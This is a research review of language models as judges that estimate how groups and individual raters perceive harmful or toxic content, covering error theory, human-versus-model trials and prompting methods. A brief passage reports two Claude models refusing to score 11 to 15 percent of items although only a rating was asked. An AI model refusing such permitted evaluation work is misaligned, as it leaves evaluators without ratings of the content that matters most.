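Wang and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. Without a profile, the models predicted near-unanimity too often. For 37% of the texts, they predicted that under 10% of the crowd would object, when this was true of only 17%. The 37% fell to 27% with a profile and to 26% with reasoning. Mentioning a profile made the models' estimates of the whole crowd less extreme and more accurate. This improvement was another general change in the ratings and did not come from recovering the viewpoint of the group in the profile.

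More varied answers could also account for some of the gain by themselves. If 30% of people object to a text and the model answers "no" for every rater, the squared error of its average answer is 0.09. If it answers "yes" for a random 10% of them, the error falls to 0.04, even though the model hasn't identified who objects.

With a profile alone, the models' predictions didn't reliably match which groups objected more or less across the dataset as a whole. They did when the models also reasoned before answering. The judges in the 23-judge study answered without reasoning first, so reasoning might reduce some of the losses found there.

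The models were much worse at predicting which texts would divide the groups. Once each group's general tendency was set aside, they predicted the direction of the remaining difference correctly less than 4 percentage points more often than chance. In a further test on two Llama models, replacing the predicted group difference with one from a randomly chosen text didn't consistently make the final answers worse. So a profile with reasoning may help an evaluator allow for a group that is stricter overall, but it will rarely identify a conversation that most Black raters consider unsafe and most White raters don't.

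GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were not among the strongest models even when they came out, so stronger models may know more about group differences than these tests suggest. The form of the question could also matter. Most of these prompts ask the model to answer as a single member of the group, whereas *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) asks models, including some from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, what fraction of the group would call an item toxic or unsafe.

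## Estimating a group's average view: theory, and trials against human raters

A model can estimate what fraction of a group, such as women, would call a comment toxic, which researchers call perspective-taking. People can do this too, and the strongest case for using models as judges starts from that fact. *From Fallback to Frontline* treats both people and models as estimators of the group's unknown average rating. An evaluator can then compare their errors directly, and a model's lack of experience as a woman matters only if it makes its estimates less accurate.

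The form of the question seems to matter. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, asked three instruction-tuned models 59 survey questions about the economy. The models either answered as individual members of a group, such as Republicans, or estimated what share of the group would choose each answer. Two of the three were much more accurate when they estimated, and the smallest was slightly less accurate. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the average earth mover's distance from the real answers was 0.64 when it answered as individuals and 0.35 when it estimated. Giving each of the four answers an equal share would have scored 0.58. When answering as individuals, the models also made groups look about twice as different from each other as they really were. The survey was not about harm, but this exaggeration may partly explain why demographic prompting did so badly on offensiveness.

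### How the error splits

The usual measure of an estimate's quality is its mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value. Part of this comes from bias, which is how far the estimates are from the truth on average. The rest comes from variance, the scatter of single estimates around their own average:

error = bias² + variance

Averaging several people's estimates reduces the scatter but leaves the bias. If their errors are unrelated, the average of k estimates has a variance of variance ÷ k. But people who share a culture tend to make some of the same mistakes. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of r, the variance of their total includes k terms for the individuals and k(k − 1) terms for the pairs, and each pair contributes r × variance. Dividing by k² and adding the squared bias gives the full formula:

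error = bias² + r × variance + (1 − r) × variance ÷ k

Adding guessers to a panel reduces only the part of the error that they don't share. If guessers are 0.10 too low on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20 and a correlation of 0.25 between them, one guesser has an expected squared error of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The average of ten guesses has an expected squared error of 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.003 = 0.023, and adding more guessers can't bring it below 0.02.

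Group members can also rate the comment for themselves. If the members are a random sample, these direct ratings are unbiased estimates of the group's average, but a single rating is crude because it can only be 0 or 1. If 60% of the group would call a comment toxic, a rating of 1 is off by 0.4 and a rating of 0 is off by 0.6. The expected squared error of one rating is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, and the average of k ratings has an expected squared error of 0.24/k.

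Now take a model with a bias of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Its error is 0.25² + 0.05² = 0.065, so it beats three direct ratings and loses to four:

| Source of the estimate | Error if 60% would call the comment toxic | Error if 95% would |
|---|---|---|
| One direct rating | 0.240 | 0.048 |
| Three direct ratings | 0.080 | 0.016 |
| Four direct ratings | 0.060 | 0.012 |
| The model | 0.065 | 0.065 |

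The model estimates the group's average view more accurately than three people's answers do, even though it is typically off by about 25 percentage points. This is because three yes-or-no answers reveal little about a divided group. When the group nearly agrees, a single member's answer is more accurate than this model's estimate.

### The trial on 120 comments

Most of the human data for the trial came from *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2025). The study used 120 social media comments, half directed at women and half at men, with equal numbers from the low, middle and high thirds of predicted toxicity. In the US, 274 women and 272 men gave their own ratings of the comments, which produced about 54 ratings per comment from each gender. The share who chose "toxic" or "very toxic" served as the true group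 average. Another 258 people then guessed those shares for women, for men or for both.

*From Fallback to Frontline* tests language models on the same guessing task and adds ratings and guesses from non-binary people. The models received the comment, the toxicity definitions people had seen, and a question about what percentage of the group would call the comment toxic. They saw none of the ratings. For all three groups, a single estimate from any of three GPT models had a lower error than a single human guess, even one from a member of the group. People's guesses were more scattered and, on average, too low. For women's views, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's direct ratings.

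Human guesses are a fairly weak baseline, though. Duan and colleagues found that guesses had a higher error than the same number of direct ratings from the target group, whatever that number was. The guesses varied less, but their bias outweighed this advantage. Guessing was worthwhile only when the budget was small and direct ratings were expensive, for example ten times the cost of an outsider's guess. Even then, the best results came from combining many cheap guesses with one to three direct ratings per comment to correct them.

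Some models did worse than the three GPT models. Whether a model beat the human guessers could depend on its family and size, and some medium-sized models beat larger ones from other families. The prompt also affected accuracy. Adding three example comments with their true percentages made OpenAI's GPT-5.1 less accurate, although more detailed prompts had generally helped the company's open-weight models.

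The comparison is slightly unfair to the models. Even 54 ratings only approximate a group's average. The direct ratings came from the same people who set the benchmark, so they share its chance errors, unlike the models' estimates. For a comment that 60% of a group would call toxic, chance error in the benchmark adds about 0.004 to a model's measured error. For non-binary people it adds about 0.016, because each comment had only about 15 direct ratings from them. The models' errors were slightly higher for this group. *From Fallback to Frontline* links this to sparse training data, but the small number of ratings could be the reason instead.

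*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from 555 Americans of how appropriate it is to, say, cry on a bus or laugh at a job interview. GPT-4.5's estimates of the average rating were closer to it than any person's own ratings were, and three later models beat at least 96% of the people. These results seem even more favourable to models than the toxicity trial's, but the trial is a better test because it included people who were trying to guess the average, while the 555 Americans gave their own opinions.

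### Why outsiders guess badly

People guessed less accurately for a gender other than their own, and women guessing men's views did especially badly. *From Fallback to Frontline* attributes outsiders' errors to two mistakes that tend to go in the same direction: picturing the wrong mix of group members, and letting their own standards affect how they think those members would react.

Suppose half of all women have experienced online harassment, and 80% of them would call a certain comment toxic, compared with 40% of other women. The true average is then 60%. A man who knows few women who have been harassed might assume that only a quarter have, which would make the average 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%. If he is also harder to offend than most women and lets this affect his guess, he might subtract another 10 points and answer 40%. Either mistake alone would give a squared error of 0.01,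 but together they give 0.04, because doubling an error quadruples its square.

According to this argument, a model's errors are less likely to line up in this way because they come from different stages of its development. Its information about the group comes mostly from pretraining, while later training and the prompt affect how it converts that information into a number. If the model also underestimated the share of harassed women in the group, but safety training had made it overstate toxicity by 10 points, the two errors would cancel and it would give the correct answer of 60%.

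The evidence for this account is indirect. The trial measured only the total error, so it can't show how large the two mistakes were or whether they had the same sign. The account also doesn't predict that women would have more trouble guessing men's views than men would have guessing women's. Duan and colleagues noticed a simpler pattern, in which guessers put toxic comments too low and healthy ones too high. Uncertainty could produce this without any effect of identity, because unsure people often stay near the middle of a scale. Insiders may have done better just because they were more certain.

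Comparing models before and after instruction tuning gives some support to the idea that their errors have separate sources. With tuning, the variance of Gemma 3 12B's estimates fell from about 0.033 to 0.001, while its average bias rose from 0.009 to 0.098. The bias figures are hard to interpret, however, because they average signed errors over all comments, so overestimates and underestimates cancel. A model that was 20 points too high on half the comments and 20 points too low on the rest would have an average bias of zero but a squared error of at least 0.04.

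### What three to five ratings are worth

The number of human raters a model is equivalent to also depends on how the evaluator combines the human ratings. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) defines a model's rater equivalence as the size of the smallest human panel that scores at least as well as the model, and proves that a poor method of combining ratings can inflate this number. The toxicity trial used plain averages, which are a poor method for very small panels. With one rater, the average is either 0% or 100%, but a group is almost never unanimous about a comment.

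A better method would account for how toxic comments usually are. If the true shares are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the best estimate is 67% after one "toxic" rating and 33% after one "not toxic" rating. With k ratings, the best estimate is the number of "toxic" ratings plus one, divided by k + 2. Its average squared error is 1/(6(k + 2)), compared with 1/(6k) for the plain average, so it improves accuracy exactly as much as adding two raters to the plain average. A model that matches the plain average of three to five ratings would then match only one to three ratings combined this way. Real comments won't follow this pattern exactly, but the correction is probably substantial.

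The result could still matter in practice. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) recommends five ratings per comment as the best balance between cost and accuracy, though it warns that no single combined label will suit every demographic group. Collecting five direct ratings from each of DIVE's 30 groups would take 150 ratings per image.

A model would be far cheaper, but its estimates would still be rough. If the true shares are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a plain average of three to five direct ratings typically misses by 18 to 24 percentage points. An evaluator can reduce this error by paying for more ratings, but asking the same model again helps very little.

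Repeated sampling can also make a biased model look precise. In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) give the example of a question to which 40% of people would say yes, but 60% of a model's simulated respondents do. With a handful of simulated answers, the confidence interval is wide and probably includes 40%. With thousands, it narrows around 60% and excludes 40%. They propose testing the model on similar questions that people have already answered, and capping the number of simulated answers at a level that keeps the intervals reliable on those questions. For yes-or-no questions, the cap also indicates how many real respondents would be as informative as the model. Applying this method to a group's views on harm would still require direct ratings from that group on some items.

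### When reasoning replaces opinion with a rubric

Letting a model reason before it answers can make its estimates worse. *From Fallback to Frontline* includes a preliminary look at the reasoning that several models wrote out while estimating non-binary people's views. The models often stopped estimating how many people would object and instead decided whether the comment met a definition of toxicity, which the researchers call criterion drift. For a comment declaring that men are trash, Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people aren't men and so weren't the target. It estimated that 42% of them would call the comment toxic, but 89% did.

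Whether the downward drift reduces accuracy depends on the model's initial estimate. On average, 63% of non-binary raters called a comment toxic. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B put the average at 79%, so reasoning made its estimates more accurate by lowering them. Qwen3 32B was already slightly too low at 61%, and reasoning made it less accurate.

Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning helped models predict which groups object more. The instructions may explain the difference. Their prompt told the models to think about how a person with a given profile might react. The toxicity trial used the models' built-in reasoning modes and a prompt full of definitions, which a model could easily treat as a checklist. A company that wants its written policy applied might prefer the checklist, but it would no longer be measuring opinion.

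### Narrower and less common groups

*From Fallback to Frontline* also uses DICES-350 to examine how model estimates change with the choice of group. That dataset has no human guesses, so it can't show whether people would have done better. In all 16 models tested, the error rose as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black and Latina women. The models also tended to do worse on less common groups, for example on Black raters than on White raters.

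Part of the increase in error for narrower groups probably comes from the small number of raters. If a third of a group would call a conversation unsafe, chance variation in the benchmark adds about 0.002 to a model's measured error when the group has 100 raters, and about 0.022 when it has ten. The analysis found that rising bias drove the increase for GPT-5.1, but small samples could still be part of the cause, because a chance error in the group's average is indistinguishable from bias in the model. The gap between Black and White raters is harder to explain by sample size, since DICES-350 has nearly as many Black raters as White ones.

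Narrower groups' views weren't always harder to predict. For several models, the error fell as the group narrowed from Generation Z to the men of that generation, and then to those men with no more than a high school education. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a group's size alone how well a model will estimate its views. The researchers suggest that these young men may be well represented in training data, which is plausible, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result.

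### Telling groups apart

A model can estimate each of two groups' views accurately and still miss the difference between them. In the DICES-350 conversation about the lynching tree, 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters called the chatbot's reply unsafe. A model that answered 53% for both groups would miss this 34-point gap entirely, but its squared error for each group would be about 0.029, which is lower than the expected squared error from averaging seven ratings from that group.

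*From Fallback to Frontline* introduces a differential test to detect this kind of blindness. For each comment, the test subtracts one group's true average from the other's and does the same with the estimated averages, then correlates the two sets of differences. A judge that gives both groups the same number gets no credit, however accurate that number is. The test covered 19 models on the 120 toxicity comments.

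When women and men guessed their own group's view, their guesses had a correlation of 0.27. The best model, GPT-5.1 with moderate reasoning, reached 0.34, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With more reasoning, its correlation dropped to 0.20.

People did better than most of the models at estimating the differences between men and non-binary people. Their correlation was 0.31, and only GPT-5.1 with low or moderate reasoning came close. Three other models had correlations between 0.05 and 0.08, and their shortfalls were statistically significant. With so many models tested, one such result could easily be due to chance, but three are less likely to be. The human figure combines men's guesses about men with non-binary people's guesses about non-binary people, so it doesn't show that anyone understood both groups. Each group could draw on its own reactions, which a model can't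 do.

Neither people nor models could predict how women's ratings differed from those of non-binary people. The researchers conclude that the two groups largely agree, and they report the spread of the true differences as 0.032. That is implausibly small for a standard deviation, because with only 15 non-binary ratings per comment, chance alone would produce a spread of about 0.1. If 0.032 is a variance, the standard deviation is about 0.18, and the groups may well differ in ways that people and models failed to predict.

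Piot and Parapar (2026), in *From Self to Other*, found signs of the same problem in judgments of hate speech. They gave three small open models an identity and asked whether another group would consider a comment hateful. Only Llama 3.1 8B clearly did better when predicting another group's view than when judging from its assigned identity. When it had a woman's identity, predicting men's views raised its chance-corrected agreement with the men's majority label from 0.03 to 0.43. But its agreement with the majority of all raters rose almost as much, from 0.04 to 0.39, so little of the improvement was specific to men.

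Llama's predictions for women and for men also agreed with each other at 0.86, while the two groups' real majority labels agreed at only 0.65. The model may have failed to capture real differences between the groups. Noise in the human labels could also explain the gap, since the dataset has only three or four ratings per comment on average, and a group's "majority" may be a single person.

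## Predicting how widely raters will disagree

A language model that can't predict how two groups' ratings will differ may still predict which content will divide raters. That would be enough to decide where to spend money on human raters. A company could use the model's ratings for replies where it predicts near-unanimity, and send the rest to a panel large and varied enough to show who objects.

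A judge's own label is also least dependable on disputed content. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares 13 models with the people who had labelled texts for earlier studies. In the studies whose human labels were more reliable, agreement between a model and one held-out person averaged about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on texts that divided people.

### Getting a distribution out of one model

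A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every candidate before choosing. If the permitted answers are "safe" and "unsafe", an evaluator can read their probabilities and treat 0.7 for "safe" as a prediction that 70% of raters would answer "safe". Occhipinti and colleagues did this with their 23 judges. An evaluator can also use repeated sampling, which means asking the same question many times and counting the answers. When the model answers immediately, this gives a noisier estimate of the same probabilities. A third method is to ask the model what percentage of raters would call the reply unsafe.

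Only the request for a percentage is about disagreement among raters. Answer probabilities and repeated sampling measure the model's uncertainty about its own answer. A model could predict with certainty both that most raters will call a reply safe and that 40% of them won't.

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told a model how often a biased coin lands heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities the model assigned to heads and tails were far from those given in the prompt. The model came much closer when it stated the percentage or wrote out a sequence of 30 flips.

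Five models then predicted how groups such as Democrats or women had answered opinion surveys and rated their interest in books. When GPT-4 stated percentages, it put an average of 23% of the probability on the wrong answers. This error was 28% when it wrote out sequences of 30 answers, and 55% when the prediction was taken from the probabilities it assigned to each answer. Giving every answer an equal share would have produced an error of only 36%. Much of the 55% error was due to overconfidence, because flattening GPT-4's answer probabilities by a fixed rule cut it to 27%. The same correction reduced Llama 3 70B's error only from 50% to 47%.

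None of those questions concerned harm, and the models are old. But the result is a reason to read the 23-judge study cautiously, because that study relied on answer probabilities. Some of its instruction-tuned judges might match groups better if asked to state percentages.

### How instruction tuning narrows answers

The overconfidence comes largely from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Occhipinti and colleagues measured it with normalised entropy, which is 0 when a judge puts all its probability on one answer and 1 when it gives every answer an equal share. The average was 0.919 for base models and 0.274 for instruction-tuned ones. On a five-point scale, a judge that puts 42% on one answer and splits the rest evenly has an entropy of about 0.92, and one that puts 84% on one answer and 16% on another has about 0.27. A group of raters split equally between two answers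 has an entropy of 0.43, which is higher than the average for instruction-tuned models but lower than the average for base models.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann et al., 2025) attributes the difference to what each kind of training rewards. Pretraining penalises a model heavily for giving a low probability to something people often write, so the model learns to cover the whole range of what people write. Later training rewards the answers that human or automated graders score highest, so a model can do well by always giving the top-scoring answer, even if people would accept several others.

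Their benchmark combines 20 datasets of survey answers and choices in behavioural experiments. A model scores 100 if it predicts the share of people giving each answer exactly, and 0 if it does no better than assuming every answer is equally common. Across 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, tuning raised scores by as much as 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The gain shrank as disagreement grew (correlation −0.942), and the base models did better on the most divided questions.

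That figure makes the pattern look tidier than it is, because Hu and colleagues calculated it from averages over groups of questions, which hide the variation between individual questions. They also read answer probabilities from the base models but asked the tuned ones for percentages, so tuning isn't the only difference being compared. A base model that spreads its probability over all the answers will be nearly right whenever people are evenly divided, even if it hasn't detected that the question is divisive. A further analysis estimated that narrower answers lowered the tuned models' scores by 1.74 points, while other effects of tuning, probably including better instruction-following, raised them by 6.46.

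Models also seem to use the top of the scale less often than people do when rating harm. *StereoTales* (2026) compares human and model ratings of how harmful 1,580 stereotyped associations are, on a scale from 1 to 5. Both gave a 1 about 14% of the time, but people gave a 5 in 5.2% of their ratings and models in 1.7%. Models gave a larger share of 4s, which accounts for most of the difference. An evaluator who used model ratings to estimate the spread of opinion would undercount the people who find something extremely harmful.

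### Two measures of predicted disagreement

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, ran the most thorough test of these methods on labelling tasks, including hate speech. All their questions have two answers, so the share of raters who answer "yes", p, determines how much the raters disagree:

variance = p × (1 − p)

The variance is 0 when all raters agree and has a maximum of 0.25 when they split evenly. Ni and colleagues calculated it from the actual share and from the model's predicted share, then correlated the two variances across items. They also measured the average gap between the predicted and actual shares.

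A judge can do well on either measure and badly on the other. If 20% of raters call a post hateful and the judge predicts 80%, the variance is 0.16 in both cases, but the judge has the opinion backwards. Here are two imaginary judges rating three posts:

| | Post A | Post B | Post C | Correlation of variances | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual share who say "hateful" | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | | |
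| Judge with every opinion reversed | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Judge that always answers 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | none | 0.17 |

The reversed judge would be perfect for choosing which posts to send to people but terrible for everything else. The judge that always outputs 0.2 has a much smaller gap but can't identify the disputed post.

### Sixty ways of asking

Ni and colleagues used five datasets. One contains posts from the social network Gab that people labelled for hate speech, and another records which of two chatbot replies people found more helpful. The other three come from a single collection of Reddit comments, labelled for whether they express positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. Every item had at least four human ratings. For each dataset, the team tested models on 1,000 random items and on 200 high-disagreement items, where at least a third of the raters disagreed with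 the majority.

The team tested models of five sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters. At each size, they compared three options: an instruction-tuned model, the same model prompted to reason step by step, and a reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, trained on problems with checkable answers such as mathematics. They tried each option with and without five rated examples in the prompt, and either asked for a percentage or sampled ten answers, for a total of 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 60 settings.

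Asking for a percentage beat sampling in 95% of comparisons on the correlation of variances and in 92.5% on the average gap. On high-disagreement items, it gave the smaller gap in 98% of comparisons. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly and without examples, the correlation on hate speech was 0.46 with percentages and 0.14 with sampling.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to sampling, because the sampling prompt asked how the majority of raters would label the post. A model that correctly expected a 60–40 split should then give the majority answer all ten times, which would look like unanimity. The same wording helps to explain why sampling predicted the majority label better, with percentages winning only 28% of comparisons. But Meister and colleagues had asked for a sequence of answers from the whole group, and stated percentages still did better.

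Sampling has not worked well with newer models either. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 40 answers per comment from each of four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The spread of a model's answers had a rank correlation of only 0.20 to 0.24 with the spread of people's answers. Making the models' answers more random brought their distributions closer to people's overall, but it didn't help GPT-5.4-mini identify the comments people disagreed on.

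A correlation of 0.46 is modest but useful. If predicted and actual variance both followed bell curves, a company that had people review the 10% of posts with the highest predicted disagreement would catch about 30% of the most disputed 10%, compared with 10% if it picked posts at random. The real figure might be higher, since a handful of ratings is a poor measure of disagreement.

### Whether reasoning helps

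Reasoning models won only 18% of comparisons on high-disagreement items. A step-by-step prompt, on the other hand, helped the ordinary models, which had a smaller gap with it in 70% of comparisons on those items and 72% on random ones. These are the average gaps on high-disagreement items, over all five model sizes, when the prompt contained no examples:

| Dataset | Ordinary model, direct answer | Ordinary model, step by step | Reasoning model |
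|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Chatbot preference | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

The reasoning models did better than direct answers on four of the five datasets. The 18% is low because it seems, from the individual results, to compare each reasoning model with the better of the ordinary model's two versions. With examples in the prompt, direct answers beat the reasoning models on four of the five datasets. So the evidence favours prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step, but it doesn't show that reasoning models are always worse than direct answers.

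The high-disagreement test also has a weakness, because a smaller gap may mean only that a model gives middling answers to everything. The actual share on every item lies between a third and two-thirds, so a judge that always answered 50% would never miss by more than 0.167, which is smaller than every average gap in the table. On random items, the reasoning models had the smaller gap in 62% of comparisons. Their answers seem to lean more strongly to one side, which narrows the gap when raters agree and widens it when they don't. On the correlation of variances, which matters most for flagging, the reasoning models did better in 40% of comparisons, but the difference was not statistically significant.

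To find out why the models differed, Ni and colleagues read the reasoning behind 40 sharply different predictions by DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. R1's reasoning usually treated all raters as applying the labelling guidelines in the same way, much as other models applied a rubric when estimating non-binary people's views. V3's reasoning more often covered how people of different backgrounds might react. When a post mocked "the left", for example, R1's reasoning was that this wasn't a protected group, while V3's was that people on the left might be offended. V3 wasn't always more accurate. It predicted that 60% of raters would call the slogan "DEFEND EUROPA" hate speech, while R1 predicted 30%, and none of the raters did.

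Results are more favourable for newer reasoning models. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested seven open models, including versions of Qwen3, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The questions were about what can be inferred from a sentence or a short story, and 100 people had answered each one. In 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, the model's answer probabilities were closer to the distribution of people's answers after it reasoned than before. This doesn't contradict Ni and colleagues, who compared reasoning models with other models, because a reasoning model may improve as it reasons and still match people less closely than an ordinary model does.

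Chen and colleagues also gave each model the reasoning text that other models had written. On one of the three datasets, the choice of text accounted for 99% of the variance in how often the top answer was right. It accounted for only 9% of the variance in how far the model's distribution of answers was from people's, while the choice of model accounted for 83%. Reasoning seems to determine which answer a model ranks first, while the probabilities of the other answers depend mostly on the model. Longer reasoning may therefore do little to help an evaluator estimate how many raters hold a minority view. Hu and colleagues likewise found no meaningful benefit from reasoning on their benchmark, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.8 without it and 39.5 with it.

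### Small models trained on human ratings

Ni and colleagues also trained two much smaller models, ModernBERT and DeBERTa-V3, to predict the share of raters who would answer "yes". The training sets had 2,000 items for hate speech and emotion, and 1,250 for chatbot preference. On random hate-speech posts, DeBERTa-V3 reached a correlation of 0.55 and an average gap of 0.115, compared with 0.46 and 0.135 for the best results from any large model that output percentages. The small models also had the best scores on all three emotion datasets.

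The small models did badly in two places. On chatbot preference, their predicted variance had almost no correlation with the actual variance, compared with 0.23 for the best large model. On high-disagreement hate-speech posts, their average gaps were 0.246 and 0.256, larger than the large models' averages. The training posts may explain the hate-speech result. If most of them drew few "hateful" labels, a small model would learn to predict low shares and be far off on posts that split raters evenly.

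A small trained model looks like the better choice for a company that wants to flag disputed hate speech and can afford the ratings. Training on 2,000 posts with four or more ratings each takes at least 8,000 ratings, and the company may need new ones for each kind of content. A large model that outputs percentages needs no ratings, so it is the natural starting point for a new product or policy.

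Human ratings also made a large difference in the 2025 contest that Leonardelli and colleagues organised. Entrants could train on ratings from the same people whose answers they had to predict. On the irony task, the winning system's predicted shares missed by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with about 26 for repeating the most common distribution from the training data. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) entered a system that relied on extra computation instead. In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, they report that averaging a model's repeated answers or taking a majority vote improved its predictions, but generating several answers and selecting the best one, which works well in mathematics, did not. The three highest-ranked systems overall predicted each rater's answer separately and then added the answers up.

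## Predicting individual raters from their past ratings

The contest systems that predicted each rater's answer separately could do so because they had earlier ratings from the same people. A judge can use such a record in place of a group label. An evaluator shows the judge items a rater has already scored, along with her scores, and asks how she would rate the next one, instead of telling it that she is a Black woman in her thirties. The evaluator can also have a model summarise her values from those ratings and put the summary in the prompt. Both methods give the judge evidence about the individual rater, which is useful because most disagreement about harm is between individuals rather than between groups.

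### One hundred examples from each person

Li and colleagues tried both methods on PluriHarms. They randomly split its 150 prompts into sets of 100 and 50. For each rater, a model received that person's scores for the first set and predicted their scores for the second. The error is the average distance between predicted and actual scores on a scale from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.20 means 20 points out of 100.

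For comparison, they also gave the models the average scores of all raters instead of the individual's own. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3.

| Judge | Error with the rater's own scores | Error with average scores | Error with neither |
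|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | | | 0.386 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.196 | 0.254 | 0.263 |
| GPT-4.1, given a written summary of values | 0.233 | 0.260 | |
| GPT-5 | 0.195 | 0.256 | |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.176 | 0.228 | |
| Kimi-K3, with reasoning | 0.168 | 0.235 | |
| SafetyAnalyst | 0.311 | 0.361 | |
| WildGuard | | | 0.364 |

The average scores serve as a control, because rated examples of any kind show a model roughly what each part of the scale means. That alone could improve its predictions, as it may have done with demographic profiles. Average scores reduced GPT-4.1's error by only 0.009, while the rater's own scores reduced it by 0.067, so most of the gain depends on whose scores the model is given.

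Shi and colleagues also give a lower bound of 0.206 on the error of judges that give everyone the same score, presumably calculated from the raters' actual scores. People differ so much that even a judge that knew the pooled average exactly would typically miss a person's score by about 21 points. GPT-4.1 with personal examples did only slightly better than this bound, and the difference is within its margin of error. Kimi-K3 clearly beat it, so the best of these judges predict individuals more accurately than any judge that gives everyone the same score.

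The predictions still miss by about 17 points. No judge could reduce this error to zero, because a person who scored the same prompt twice would often give two different numbers. The raters scored each prompt only once, so we can't tell from the data how much the predictions could still improve.

The two specialised safety models did much worse. WildGuard, which classifies prompts as harmful or harmless, had an error of 0.403 when Li and colleagues used its yes-or-no answers, which is worse than random guessing. This is partly due to the format, since an answer of 0 or 1 is off by half the scale whenever a rater chooses the middle. Using WildGuard's probabilities instead reduced the error to 0.364. SafetyAnalyst, which lists and weighs the harms and benefits that could follow from a prompt, had an error of 0.311 even with weights fitted to each rater. These models have 7 and 8 billion parameters,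 but size doesn't seem to be the main problem, because the general-purpose Qwen3-14B reached 0.209 with personal examples.

Among the general models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to rate 11.3% of the items and Claude Opus 4 refused 14.9%, although the prompt asked only for a score. If they mostly refused the worst prompts, an evaluator who used them would lack ratings of the content that matters most.

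### Written summaries of a person's values

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) replaced the list of 100 scores, which is hard to read, with a value profile, a short description in plain language. One model read some of a rater's past ratings and listed values that might explain them. Another, Gemma 2 9B, used the list to predict the rater's other ratings. They trained Gemma on half of the raters and tested it on the other half, so its only information about the test raters' ratings came from their profiles.

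They measured how much each kind of information about a rater improved the predictions:

usable information = loss without the information − loss with it

The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the rater's actual answer. It falls from 0.69 to 0.22 if that probability rises from 50% to 80%. These are the results for online comments that people had rated for hate speech:

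| What the model knew about the rater | Accuracy | Usable information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.5% | 0 |
| Demographics, attitudes and online experience | 70.7% | 0.003 |
| Value profile | 74.8% | 0.060 |
| Up to 8 past ratings | 75.5% | 0.069 |
| Up to 32 past ratings | 76.3% | 0.079 |

The value profile kept 76% of the information in the past ratings, and over 70% on each of the four large datasets, including DICES. Demographics added little except on a survey of political opinions, where party and ideology were highly informative.

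Value summaries helped less on PluriHarms, where they improved GPT-4.1's predictions less than half as much as the examples did. Training may explain the difference. Gemma was trained on other people's profiles and ratings, while GPT-4.1 had to turn a list of values into a number without such training, and knowing that someone cares about fairness isn't enough to predict whether they would rate a prompt 40 or 60.

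One advantage of a value profile is that the rater can read and correct it. It needs checking because different values can lead to the same ratings, so the model that writes the profile may infer the wrong ones. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that people may not want others to infer their values at all.

### How much of the gain is just severity

Past ratings show both how severely a person rates in general and which content they object to. Suppose three prompts have average scores of 30, 50 and 70. One rater gives them 50, 70 and 90, and another gives 70, 50 and 30. A judge that adds each rater's average difference to the prompts' average scores will predict the first, more severe rater perfectly. The second rater's average difference is zero, so the judge will predict the average scores and miss by 40 points on two of the three prompts.

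A judge that had learned only how severe each rater is could still be useful, but it would not identify the content that divides people. In the DICES-350 conversation about the lynching tree, it would predict objections from the raters who object to most things, whether or not they objected to this reply.

The obvious check is a baseline that adds the rater's severity, meaning their usual difference from the average, to a model's prediction of the average score. Li and colleagues don't report one, but a rough calculation is possible. If errors follow a bell curve, the square of the average error behaves like a variance, so the squares from separate sources of error add up. GPT-4.1's squared error was 0.254² with average scores and 0.196² with personal ones, a drop of 0.026. Differences between people rating the same prompt contribute 0.206², or 0.042. Severity would have to make up about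 60% of that 0.042 to account for the whole gain, which seems too much.

Harm scores don't follow a bell curve closely, so this is weak evidence. Some of the remaining gain could also come from how people use the scale. If someone nearly always answers 0 or 100, a judge that has seen their answers can avoid middle scores without learning anything about their values. A better baseline would adjust for each rater's spread as well as their average.

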